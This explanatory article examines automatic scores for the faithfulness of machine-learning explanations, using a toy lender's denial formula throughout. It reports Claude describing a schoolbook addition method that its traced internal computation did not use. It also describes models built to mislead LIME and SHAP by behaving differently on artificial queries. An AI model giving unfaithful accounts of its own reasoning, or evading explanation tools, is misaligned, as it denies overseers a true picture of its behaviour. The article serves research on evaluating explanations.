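# Can the quality of an explanation be measured without human judges?

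## What does it mean to measure the quality of an explanation?

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to tell people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. The best-performing models, especially neural networks, contain millions of learned parameters or more, and nobody can find the reason for an output just by reading them. Researchers have developed many methods for producing explanations, but these can disagree about the same output of the same model. Anyone who relies on an explanation, such as a doctor, a bank's compliance officer or an engineer looking for a fault, needs some way to tell a good one from a bad one. Asking people is slow and expensive, and for some purposes it is the wrong test, so researchers are interested in scores that a computer can calculate alone. An explanation can be good in several ways, and what a score measures depends on which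 of them its designer had in mind.

### Models, features and four forms of explanation

A model is a function that turns an input into an output. The input consists of separate items called features, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the entries in a loan applicant's file. An output such as "deny" is usually based on a score, a number that is higher the more strongly the model supports that output.

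Take a toy lender. Its model checks an applicant's file for four adverse factors: a short credit history (h), high utilization (u, meaning that she already uses much of the credit available to her), delinquency (d, a record of late payment) and inquiries (q, recent applications for credit elsewhere). Each factor is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The value 0 also serves as the baseline, the reference value that replaces a feature when somebody "removes" it. The score for denial is

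s = 4hu + 3d + 2.5q

An applicant with all four factors scores 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5, and the lender turns her down. Because the formula multiplies h by u, a short history and high utilization add 4 together but nothing separately. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses these numbers to examine the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse.

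A feature attribution can explain the denial by giving every feature a number for its contribution to the output. For this applicant, one example is (2, 2, 3, 2.5), in the order h, u, d, q. With images, software usually displays the numbers as a heatmap over the picture. A rationale names a set of important features, such as {delinquency, inquiries}, without giving numbers. American denial notices are roughly rationales, since the law requires lenders to state the "principal reasons" but not how much each one weighed.

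A counterfactual describes a changed input that would have led to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave the standard example, in which a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year learns that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. The toy lender could tell its applicant that her score would have been 5.5 with ordinary utilization and everything else unchanged (whether that is low enough depends on the lender's cut-off). Finally, an explanation can consist of words, such as "We declined your application because you have a short credit history and already use most of your available credit." Language models will write such sentences about their own answers if asked.

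Even a correct explanation can leave a false impression. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000, whom a lender advises to raise her balance to $14,000. The advice is correct if only her balance changes, but she might naturally assume that it will also hold if she earns a little more, saves $5,000 a year and reapplies at 34. By then her age and income will have changed too, and with a complex model nothing guarantees that the advice still holds.

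### Faithfulness, plausibility and utility

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities that people can mean when they call an explanation "good". Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model's actual behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing people find it, whether or not it is true of the model. Utility is how much it improves a person's performance on a stated task, such as catching the model's mistakes. The distinction matters because the three don't always increase or decrease together.

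*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) contains a simple example of an explanation that is convincing but false. Researchers asked the language model Claude how it had added 36 and 59, and the reply described the method taught in school, in which you carry the 1. The researchers also traced the computation inside the model, which *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes in technical detail. They found that one path roughly estimated the sum while a parallel path determined its last digit, and combining the two gave 95. The tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so this account is partial too, but the procedure it describes is different from the one in the reply.

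Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately built a misleading explanation. Their model used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend while on bail. They then searched for if-then rules that would reproduce the model's predictions without mentioning race or gender, and would include factors law students thought proper, such as earlier time in jail. The rules they found agreed with the model on 98.2% of the test cases. Of the law students who saw the model itself, 9.1% said they would trust it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw only the rules. Each percentage is based on roughly ten people, but the gap is large enough to be meaningful even with such small groups.

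If two features always take the same value, a rule that uses one of them will perfectly predict the output of a model that uses the other. Only an input where one feature changes and the other doesn't would expose the difference. So agreement between an explanation's predictions and the model's, which Lakkaraju and Bastani call fidelity, does not guarantee faithfulness, even when the agreement is total.

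An explanation can also look absurd and still be faithful to the model. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) mentions heatmaps for a cancer classifier that highlight the name of the hospital on the scan. A radiologist would dismiss such a heatmap, but it accurately shows what a bad model relies on, and the developer needs to see it.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would rely on the model more when it was right and make better decisions. Yet every highlight would misrepresent what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any correlation between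 how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will produce some of the same benefit.

The usefulness of an explanation also depends on the user. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a loan applicant with a scientist studying protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list on which every item would change the outcome. The scientist can weed out false leads and would rather have too many leads than miss a true one.

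Jacovi and Goldberg think people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who could tell whether it is true of a model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that a viewer who sees a strange heatmap cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is wrong, and that a reassuring heatmap might come from a faulty explanation of a faulty model. Gilpin and colleagues also cite a 1978 psychological finding that people accept empty, "placebic" information as long as it has the grammatical form of an explanation.

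The argument doesn't apply to the toy lender, because anyone can check an explanation of it against the formula. But it is hard to refute for models that nobody can read, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgment of an explanation's quality. They also say that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Explanations lose something because they simplify, and they call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn". If faithfulness comes in degrees, it may be possible to measure it.

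### With people or without them

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed a classification of evaluations that the field still uses widely. They define a system as interpretable if it can explain or present itself in terms that a person understands. The most direct test is what they call application-grounded evaluation, in which real users carry out the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanation, or students use a homework-hint system and then take a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such experiments to include explanations written by people for comparison. For the toy lender, an experimenter might send notices to applicants whose files contain an error and count how many find the error.

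Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to be different. Choosing between explanations measures plausibility, while success at prediction is a form of utility.

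Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formula as a proxy for quality, such as the number of features an explanation mentions, on the assumption that shorter explanations are easier to follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this most appropriate where earlier experiments with people had already validated the proxy, so in their view the method still relies indirectly on human evaluation.

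Later writers have used the term "functionally-grounded" differently. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language-processing models, uses it for evaluation that checks how accurately an explanation reflects the model, which is faithfulness. This changes what evidence a formula needs. A formula that stands in for human understanding needs evidence that people understand better when it gives a high value. But faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, and if Jacovi and Goldberg are right, people's approval of an explanation is no evidence that a formula measures it, so the formula has to be validated in some other way.

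Experiments with people are rare in any case. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian on a keyword search that found 18,254 papers on explainability and related topics. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, included any form of human study. The search will have missed some studies, but probably not enough to change this result much. Formulas are common. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use them and sorted the contents into 41 groups.

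### Human judgment inside automatic scores

Some of these formulas still rely on human input. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang et al., 2016) introduced one of them, the pointing game, for image classifiers. Software finds the brightest point of a heatmap and checks whether it lies on an object of the right kind that human annotators have marked in the picture. If it does, the heatmap scores a hit, and the final score is the share of hits among all attempts. Nobody has to look at the heatmaps, but the annotators marked where the object is, which may not be the part of the image that the classifier uses. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap will peak on the water and count as a miss.

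*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) raises the same worry and suggests that the misses may be the most instructive cases, because they show the classifier using unexpected parts of the image. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) list the pointing game as a human evaluation metric. They prefer to leave people out of the evaluation so that the result reflects how the classifier approaches the problem, and they propose two scores that depend only on how its output changes as parts of the image are removed or restored. For text, the counterpart of the pointing game is to compare a model's highlighted words with those that annotators highlighted. Sun treats such agreement as a sign of plausibility.

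Scores based on annotation are still useful, although they don't show by themselves whether an explanation is faithful. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) pairs the pointing game with a test based on the classifier alone, because a heatmap that passes the classifier test but fails the pointing game suggests that the classifier has learned something effective but counterintuitive. In the strict sense, a human-independent score is a number that a computer derives from the model and the explanation without human ratings, annotations or test subjects, although a person still chooses the formula and the baseline.

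### Two explanations of one denial

The toy lender's applicant, who has 9.5 points, could receive one of two attributions, A = (2, 2, 3, 2.5) or B = (4, 4, 3, 2.5), or one of two rationales, P = {d, q} or Q = {h, d}.

| Factor | Attribution A | Attribution B | Rationale P | Rationale Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history (h) | 2 | 4 | | named |
| High utilization (u) | 2 | 4 | | |
| Delinquency (d) | 3 | 3 | named | named |
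| Inquiries (q) | 2.5 | 2.5 | named | |

A and B differ only in how they treat history and utilization, which jointly add 4 points. A splits those points evenly, as would the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. Its entries add up to the applicant's score of 9.5. B gives each factor the full 4 points because correcting either one alone would lower her score by 4. Its entries add up to 13.5, which is more than her score.

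P consists of the two largest entries in A, and Shanklin and colleagues point out how a notice of this kind can harm the applicant. If the utilization entry is a mistake, she has no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help her more than correcting either factor P names. Q at least names one member of the interacting pair, but that member is her short history, which would have added no points if her utilization had been ordinary. Q also omits the inquiries, which count against her whatever else is in the file.

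The official interpretation of the American rule requires lenders to give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The model scored all four factors, and anyone can work out every number in A and B from the formula. Is A or B the better attribution, and should the lender's letter list P or Q?

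## How are faithfulness scores computed without people?

Most scores that need no human judge come from changing the input, running the model again and comparing the new output with what the explanation implies. For the toy lender, a researcher removes adverse factors from the applicant's file and checks how her 9.5 points change. A program can do this once somebody has decided which features to remove, what to put in their place and how to turn the results into a number.

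Those decisions allow many different scores. The survey by Dembinsky and colleagues sorts scores into 41 groups, of which 18 measure faithfulness directly (they call it fidelity), while others measure properties such as an explanation's length or the time it takes to produce. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a known or supposed right answer, which comes from human annotation in 69 of those publications. The next largest group has 75 publications, which propose removing or restoring features in the order an explanation ranks them. Feature attributions have by far the most options, with 25 suitable groups, whereas researchers have applied only two groups to explanations in words.

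### Removing or keeping what a rationale names

Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for rationales in 2020. Both start from a text, a model's output and the set of words R that the rationale names. For comprehensiveness, a program deletes those words and measures how far the model's score falls:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

If the model relied on the words, the fall should be large, so higher is better. For sufficiency loss, the program deletes everything else:

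sufficiency loss = s(x) − s(x with only R)

If the words were enough to produce the output, the model's score should hardly change, so a lower value is better. DeYoung and colleagues used the probability of the predicted class as s, but the lender's points work just as well.

| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with only it | Sufficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (delinquency, inquiries) | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
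| Q (short history, delinquency) | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |

Q is better on comprehensiveness and P is better on sufficiency loss. No pair of factors does better than Q on the first measure or better than P on the second. The two measures disagree because of the term 4hu. Removing the short history loses all 4 of the term's points, but keeping the short history without the high utilization preserves none of them.

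To apply these scores to an attribution, researchers first turn it into a rationale by taking its highest entries. The scores depend on how many entries they take, so DeYoung and colleagues also averaged the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve extends the same idea to a complete ranking. The program removes the feature with the highest attribution, then the next highest, and so on, recording the model's score each time. A good ranking should make the score collapse early. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, summarise the curve by its average height over L removals:

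deletion = (1/L) × [s(x without its top 1) + … + s(x without its top L)]

A lower average height is better. Some researchers instead report the average fall, called the "area over the perturbation curve" (AOPC), for which higher is better.

Attribution A ranks delinquency first, then inquiries, then the tied pair of history and utilization. Removing the factors in that order takes the applicant from 9.5 points to 6.5, 4, 0 and 0, an average of about 2.6. B puts history and utilization first, which gives 5.5, 5.5, 2.5 and 0, an average of about 3.4. A does better because high utilization adds no points once the short history is removed, so B's second removal changes nothing. But if the researcher stops after one removal, B does better, with 5.5 points to A's 6.5.

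An average of 2.6 means little by itself, because few scores come with a clear threshold for a good explanation, as Dembinsky and colleagues found. They recommend comparing a score with that of a naive or random explanation. The toy lender's average over all possible orders of removal is about 2.7, so A is barely better than chance and B is worse.

For insertion, the program starts from an empty or degraded input and restores the highest-ranked features first. A good ranking should bring the score back quickly, so a higher average is better. On the toy lender, A's insertion average is about 5.9 and B's is about 5.1. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed both the insertion and deletion scores in *RISE*, using a blurred copy of the image as the starting point for insertion and setting pixels to zero for deletion. When both tests use the same replacement values, restoring the top k features is the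 same as removing all the others, so insertion amounts to a deletion test that removes the lowest-ranked features first.

### Checking the numbers in an attribution

Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the features. If A gave delinquency 300 points instead of 3, its curves would not change. Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests the numbers too. The program alters the input many times, uses the attribution to predict how far the score will fall each time, and compares that with the actual fall:

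infidelity = average of (predicted fall − observed fall)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. When features are either present or absent, the predicted fall is the sum of the entries for the removed features. For a feature on a scale, such as income, the program multiplies the entry by the size of the change.

Faithfulness correlation, from a 2020 paper by Bhatt, Weller and Moura, uses the same two quantities. The program removes random sets of a fixed size and calculates the correlation between the predicted and observed falls. The best value is 1. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying every entry in A by ten wouldn't change this score but would make A's infidelity much worse.

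Neither formula specifies how many features to remove together. The table gives both scores for every possible number in the toy example, averaged over all sets of that many features.

| Factors removed together | Infidelity of A | Infidelity of B | Correlation for A | Correlation for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.45 | −0.34 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 0.95 | −0.92 |
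| 4 | 0 | 16 | undefined | undefined |

B is perfect when the program removes one factor at a time. For example, removing history alone lowers the score by 4 points, as B predicts and A does not. When the program removes everything, the score falls by 9.5, which A predicts exactly. B predicts a fall of 13.5, so its error is 4 points and its squared error is 16. No attribution can be perfect on both tests, because the single removals require entries that total 13.5 and removing everything requires a total of 9.5. When the program removes factors in pairs, A and B have the same infidelity but very different correlations.

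These results don't come from measurement error, because the toy lender's formula is known and the arithmetic is exact. Shanklin and colleagues prove the general point with another four-feature model, for which infidelity, sufficiency loss and comprehensiveness each rank a different one of three attributions best. They conclude that the scores test different claims. A rationale might mean "the output depends on these features" or "these features are enough", and a bare list of features doesn't show which is meant.

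### What does it mean to remove a feature?

Most models cannot run on an input with a missing value, so the program has to replace a removed feature with some baseline value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual baselines as all zeros, the average of the data, a value drawn from the training data, or a degraded version of the input such as a blurred image. The choice of baseline can change which explanation scores better. Suppose the baseline for the toy lender is a typical approved customer who also has high utilization. "Removing" utilization now leaves it at 1. Keeping only Q then gives the applicant 7 points instead of 3, so Q's sufficiency loss drops from 6.5 to 2.5, while P's stays at 4. Q now scores better than P on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency loss, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

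For denial notices, the official interpretation of the American rule gives two example baselines: the average scores of applicants at or slightly above the passing mark, and the average scores of all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues favour a baseline near the passing mark because a notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, who proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, illustrated it with a much more favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each predictor. No such guidance exists for photographs. A baseline of zero usually means black, which may be the actual colour of part of the subject, such as a cat.

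A second difficulty is that removing features can produce out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike any in the model's training data. A low score might mean that the model relied on the missing features, or only that it behaves erratically on strange inputs. This is mostly not a problem for the toy lender, because any combination of its four factors could occur in a real file. But removing income from a real lender's file might leave the model with an applicant who has no income and pays a large mortgage on time.

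Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, give clear evidence that this happens with text. They used RoBERTa, a language model that learns by guessing hidden words and so has a special placeholder for a missing word. They trained models in the ordinary way for a specific task, then hid every word in the input. The models did worse than a rule that always guesses the most common answer. A model that handled missing words properly would have matched that rule, so part of the drop in performance was not caused by the loss of useful information.

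Simple precautions help a little. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels, which keeps the image more natural but leaves most of the ranking untested. Others replace the removed features with more plausible substitutes, such as synonyms or values from a similar example. Another option is to average the model's output over the values the missing features tend to take, given the remaining ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that the distribution of these values is hard to estimate, and that this method agrees with replacing the features independently only when the features are independent of one another. Otherwise, the more realistic method measures something somewhat different.

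### When the explanation and the test use the same rule

B's perfect infidelity score in the one-at-a-time test is less impressive than it looks. B came from removing one factor at a time and recording how far the output fell. The test repeats that calculation, so the answers match.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) make this objection in general form in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. Many scores measure how well an attribution predicts the model's output on artificial inputs near the original. For any such score, one can define an attribution method that minimises the error on those same inputs, which guarantees it the best score. Some popular methods already come close to this. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs on random variations of the input, so a test that generates its inputs the same way favours LIME. SHAP, which uses Shapley values, amounts to a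 similar fit on inputs where some features have been replaced with average values.

The result is still true. B does predict the effect of correcting a single error in the file, which might be exactly what an applicant checking for mistakes wants. But a high score cannot justify the removal rule that the explanation and the test share, so someone has to argue for that rule separately.

### Remove and retrain

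Sara Hooker and colleagues tackled the problem of strange inputs in 2019 with a procedure they called Remove and Retrain, or ROAR. It needs a complete dataset rather than one input:

1. Train a model and use the attribution method to rank the features of every example.
2. Replace the highest-ranked features, for instance the top 10% of pixels in each image, with an uninformative value such as the dataset average.
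3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered examples and measure its accuracy on test examples altered in the same way.
4. Repeat with larger fractions, and compare the results with those for features chosen at random.

A large fall in accuracy is a good result because it suggests that the explanation method found features that mattered. The new model was exposed to gaps throughout its training, so the gaps themselves should no longer cause errors.

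However, the new model may work differently from the old one. If delinquency and inquiries always appear together in the lender's records, a model retrained without delinquency can get the same information from inquiries without losing accuracy. Delinquency would then look unimportant under ROAR, although the lender's actual model adds 3 points for it. Hooker and colleagues recognised that their procedure could not distinguish an unfaithful explanation from redundant data. A later version deals with this by recalculating the rankings after each removal.

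Gevaert and colleagues note that the gaps can also carry information, since the shape or position of a patch of average colour may help the new model recognise what used to be there. Madsen and colleagues add that the procedure leaks the correct label, which can happen because the label influences which features are removed. They also object to the amount of computation the retraining takes. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison, arguing that it measures how informative features are in the data instead of how a particular model uses them. That seems right. ROAR can help a researcher choose between attribution methods, but the lender cannot use it to determine whether A or B is the better explanation of this denial.

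### Training a model to cope with gaps

Madsen and colleagues propose preparing the model for the test during the final stage of training. They leave half of the examples in each batch intact and hide a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, in the other half. The model learns to handle hidden words while learning its normal task, so nobody needs to train a substitute later, and the model under test can be the one that people use.

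The researchers then check whether the repair worked. They hide the words an explanation ranks highest in the test inputs, then use a statistical test to compare the model's internal activity on those inputs with its activity on validation examples that have words hidden at random. The test can detect out-of-distribution inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that inputs are in-distribution. With the special training, the inputs passed consistently, except in a few datasets when every word was hidden. The researchers attribute those failures to the test because accuracy remained normal.

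The special training did not reduce accuracy on complete texts across 16 classification datasets. But it took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and the larger of two RoBERTa models sometimes failed to train properly on two synthetic tasks.

Madsen and colleagues score an attribution method by hiding the top-ranked words, recalculating the attribution on what remains, and repeating until no words are left. The score is the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for hiding words at random. Recalculating can greatly change the result. If the toy lender recalculates B after removing the short history, utilization drops from 4 to 0 and delinquency moves to the top. The applicant's score then goes 5.5, 2.5, 0, 0, with an average of 2. That is the best deletion result any order can achieve, whereas the original B did worse than chance. But this result measures the method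 that produced B rather than the original list, which is all the applicant receives.

On a dataset of film reviews, the area was 51.6% for a method that hides each word in turn and records the effect, and 12.2% for a method that uses the model's gradient (how steeply its output changes with small changes in the input). A variant that multiplies the gradient by the input scored −3.7%, worse than picking words at random. The best result, 56.4%, came from a method that searches for the order of hiding words that gives the highest score. The two leading methods hide words the same way the test does, which accounts for some of their advantage. They also distinguish words that support the output from words that count against it, which the plain gradient method does not. Madsen and colleagues leave readers to decide whether the comparison is fair.

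A model has to be trained this way, which is a practical obstacle. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) present such models as one of three promising new directions for the field, but they also observe that companies tend to choose off-the-shelf, general-purpose models and think about explanations later. A lender that retrained its model to make it testable would learn about the new model but still wouldn't know why the old one had rejected the applicant.

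### Using only real inputs

Rawal and colleagues avoid artificial inputs altogether. They set three conditions for a score. The first, local contextualization, is that the best-scoring explanation can change when the input changes. The second, model relativism, is that it can change when the model changes. The third, on-manifold evaluation, is that the score does not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the real data. Any score described so far that alters the input of a fixed model may fail this condition.

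The AXE score measures whether an explanation's top-ranked features are enough to predict the model's decision. For each input, a program finds the k other cases in the dataset that are most similar on the top n features alone, and uses the model's decisions on those cases to guess its decision on the input. The score is the share of correct guesses over the whole dataset. In one example, four attribution methods disagreed about why a neural network had classified a patient as diabetic. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4.

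For the toy lender, suppose that all sixteen possible files are equally common and that the lender refuses anyone with more than 5 points. It refuses everyone with both delinquency and inquiries, so P predicts the applicant's refusal perfectly. It refuses only three quarters of the people with a short history and delinquency, so Q predicts it less well. If the lender raises the limit to 6 points, it refuses a quarter of the first group and half of the second, and Q becomes the better predictor. The lender refuses the applicant, who has 9.5 points, under either limit. Unlike the other scores, AXE depends on the lender's limit, because it concerns the decision rather than the points behind it.

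AXE's most impressive result comes from an experiment with models built to mislead explanation methods. Rawal and colleagues used models that made decisions about credit and crime from a single protected attribute, such as sex or race. An earlier attack had disguised these models so that LIME or SHAP would attribute the decisions to a harmless "foil" feature. Both methods query the model on artificial inputs, and the disguised models could use the foil on those inputs while still using the protected attribute on real ones. The researchers wrote accurate explanations that ranked the protected attribute first and false ones that ranked a foil first, then compared their scores. AXE scored the accurate ones higher in all ten tests. A score that adds random noise to the top-ranked features failed three of the ten tests, and one that adds noise to the remaining features failed seven.

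But AXE succeeded here because the foils predicted the decisions less well than the protected attribute did. It could not distinguish race from a postcode that matched race perfectly in the lender's data, because only artificial inputs would separate the two, and AXE excludes those.

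## How can a faithfulness score itself be tested?

Rationale Q does better on comprehensiveness and P does better on sufficiency loss, and neither formula shows which result the lender should trust. Asking people to decide would bring back the human judgment that the scores are supposed to replace. But researchers can check some properties of a score without human judges, such as whether its results are stable and whether it ranks a serious explanation above a random one. They can also build a model whose workings they know and see whether the score ranks the correct explanation highest.

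### Are the results stable?

Psychologists have a similar problem with tests of intelligence or personality. Nobody can look up a person's true level to compare with the result, so they check a test's reliability, meaning how consistent its results are. A test must be reliable to be valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to, but a reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues applied this approach to scores for heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019).

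They trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and explained its outputs on 10,000 test images with four attribution methods. Their control was an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the classifier. They scored the heatmaps by deletion, by a reversed version that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, and by the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of removing that pixel alone.

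Each image then acts like a judge who ranks the explanation methods, and a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha shows how far the judges agree:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, for deletion of 100 pixels. Removing the edge detector, which had consistently ranked low, reduced that value to 0.37. The lowest value for the correlation score was 0.04.

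The replacement colour also affected the rankings. On deletion, a method called gradient × input ranked first when the average colour replaced the removed pixels, but SHAP ranked first when random colours did. The edge detector got some of the best scores on reversed deletion. It assigns low values to large patches of uniform colour, and painting over those patches removes little that the classifier needs. So a heatmap that contains no information about a model can get a good faithfulness score.

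However, a low alpha does not always mean the score is flawed. For an applicant with ordinary utilization and the other three adverse factors, the methods behind attributions A and B both give (0, 0, 3, 2.5), so even a perfect score would rank them as equal, though it might rank one above the other for the original applicant. If the best method varies from case to case, a good score will have a low alpha. The result does show that a method's average over past images is a poor guide to which heatmap will be best for the next one. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and present their findings as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

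Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, developed a broader test called MetaQuantus. They disturb the image or the model and measure how the faithfulness score changes. If the disturbance is too small to change the predicted class, the score should hardly change and should rank explanation methods as before. If it is large enough to change the prediction, the score should get clearly worse. MetaQuantus combines the results into a number from 0 to 1 (higher is better). On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a version of deletion got 0.70 and faithfulness correlation got 0.48.

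One component of that 0.48 is especially bad. After tiny disturbances, only about a third of the explanation methods kept their original rank under faithfulness correlation. The ImageNet experiment compared three methods, so shuffling them at random would also have kept a third in place on average.

But a score can also pass this part of the test for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. A score called Complexity, which measures only how widely an attribution spreads its values across the features, kept the methods in the same order, although its formula doesn't involve the model. In the test with large disturbances, scores should get worse after the researchers scramble the model's parameters, but an explanation of the scrambled model can be perfectly faithful to it. Hedström and colleagues accept that their framework cannot establish validity, because that would require correct explanations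 to compare with.

### Do different scores agree?

If several scores all measured faithfulness, they should rise and fall together. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the correlation between deletion and the single-pixel score ranged from 0 to 0.34, depending on the explanation method. Even two versions of deletion that differed only in the replacement colour had correlations of just 0.57 to 0.77.

Faithfulness scores disagree on tabular data as well as images, as Barr, Fatsi and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023). For explanations in words, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two faithfulness scores gave opposite results on about 48% of the cases in one set of questions. In 2023, Xuhong Li and colleagues created a benchmark called M4 to compare attribution methods across several scores, types of data and models. A common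 benchmark makes disagreements easier to see, but it doesn't show which score is right.

Agreement between scores doesn't prove that they are sound, since scores that share a removal rule can share its faults. When scores disagree, they may be testing different claims, as the toy lender's scores do, so none of them is necessarily faulty. Shanklin and colleagues make the general point that knowing how reliably a score measures something does not establish that it is the right thing to measure.

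### Can a score recognise a random explanation?

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a more direct test. They define a score's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

diagnosticity = P(the score prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

To calculate diagnosticity, a researcher needs pairs in which one explanation, u, is known to be more faithful than the other, v, but the score under test is supposed to determine that. Chan and colleagues call this a paradox. They get around it by using pairs in which u is very likely to be more faithful. They produce u with an established attribution method and v by giving every word a random number. Unlike the random numbers, the method's output is based on the model. They prove that if the chance of having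 a pair the wrong way round is less than ε, the estimated diagnosticity will be within ε of the true value.

They tested six scores on two sets of film reviews and one of news articles, using two text classifiers, BERT (a pretrained language model) and a smaller convolutional neural network (CNN). For each classifier and dataset, they made 8,000 pairs. The table gives the averages and the number of model runs needed to score one explanation.

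| Score | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency loss | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (correlation as words return) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with the effects of removing words | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

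The last score does so badly mainly because removing one word rarely changes a decision, so both explanations usually fail and receive the same score. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency loss, which are fast to compute and among the most diagnostic scores.

The evidence for the scores' exact order is weaker. On BERT, comprehensiveness leads sufficiency loss by 3.1 percentage points. Each figure could be off by as much as ε, so the proof guarantees that order only if ε is below about 1.5%. Nobody measured ε; Chan and colleagues assume it is small. The test is also fairly easy, since a score only has to spot random numbers. That ability may not help a lender choose between A and B, which are both serious explanations.

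The toy lender shows that the paradox hasn't entirely gone away. Suppose a researcher assumes that P is faithful and compares it with the five other pairs of factors. P does better than all five on sufficiency loss but better than only one on comprehensiveness. If the researcher assumes instead that Q is faithful, Q does better than four of the other pairs on comprehensiveness and better than two on sufficiency loss. Which score looks more diagnostic therefore depends on which rationale the researcher assumes is faithful. Chan and colleagues reduce this risk by using several attribution methods, but some of those methods alter the text and record how the output changes, much as the scores do.

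Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, used deletion to test heatmaps for VGG-16, a well-known image classifier. At first, removing pixels at random lowered the classifier's score faster than removing the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions of a picture. Taken at face value, this means that random numbers explain the classifier better than Grad-CAM does.

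Wang and Wang suspected that the pattern of the gaps was responsible. Random removal leaves isolated specks all over the picture, unlike anything in a normal photograph, while Grad-CAM's pixels form a solid patch. They tested this by removing pixels at random within the area that Grad-CAM ranked highest. The classifier's score then fell faster than with either random removal across the whole picture or removal in Grad-CAM's own order. The result therefore depended on where the pixels were, as a faithfulness score should, but also on how scattered they were. The three attribution methods that did best in the same experiment also produce scattered pixels.

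This makes low diagnosticity hard to interpret. If a score rates random numbers above Grad-CAM, the score may be biased or Grad-CAM may be unfaithful, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. High diagnosticity shows that a score responds to some property that established methods have and random numbers lack. That property is probably related to faithfulness, but it could include something as irrelevant as the shape of the gaps.

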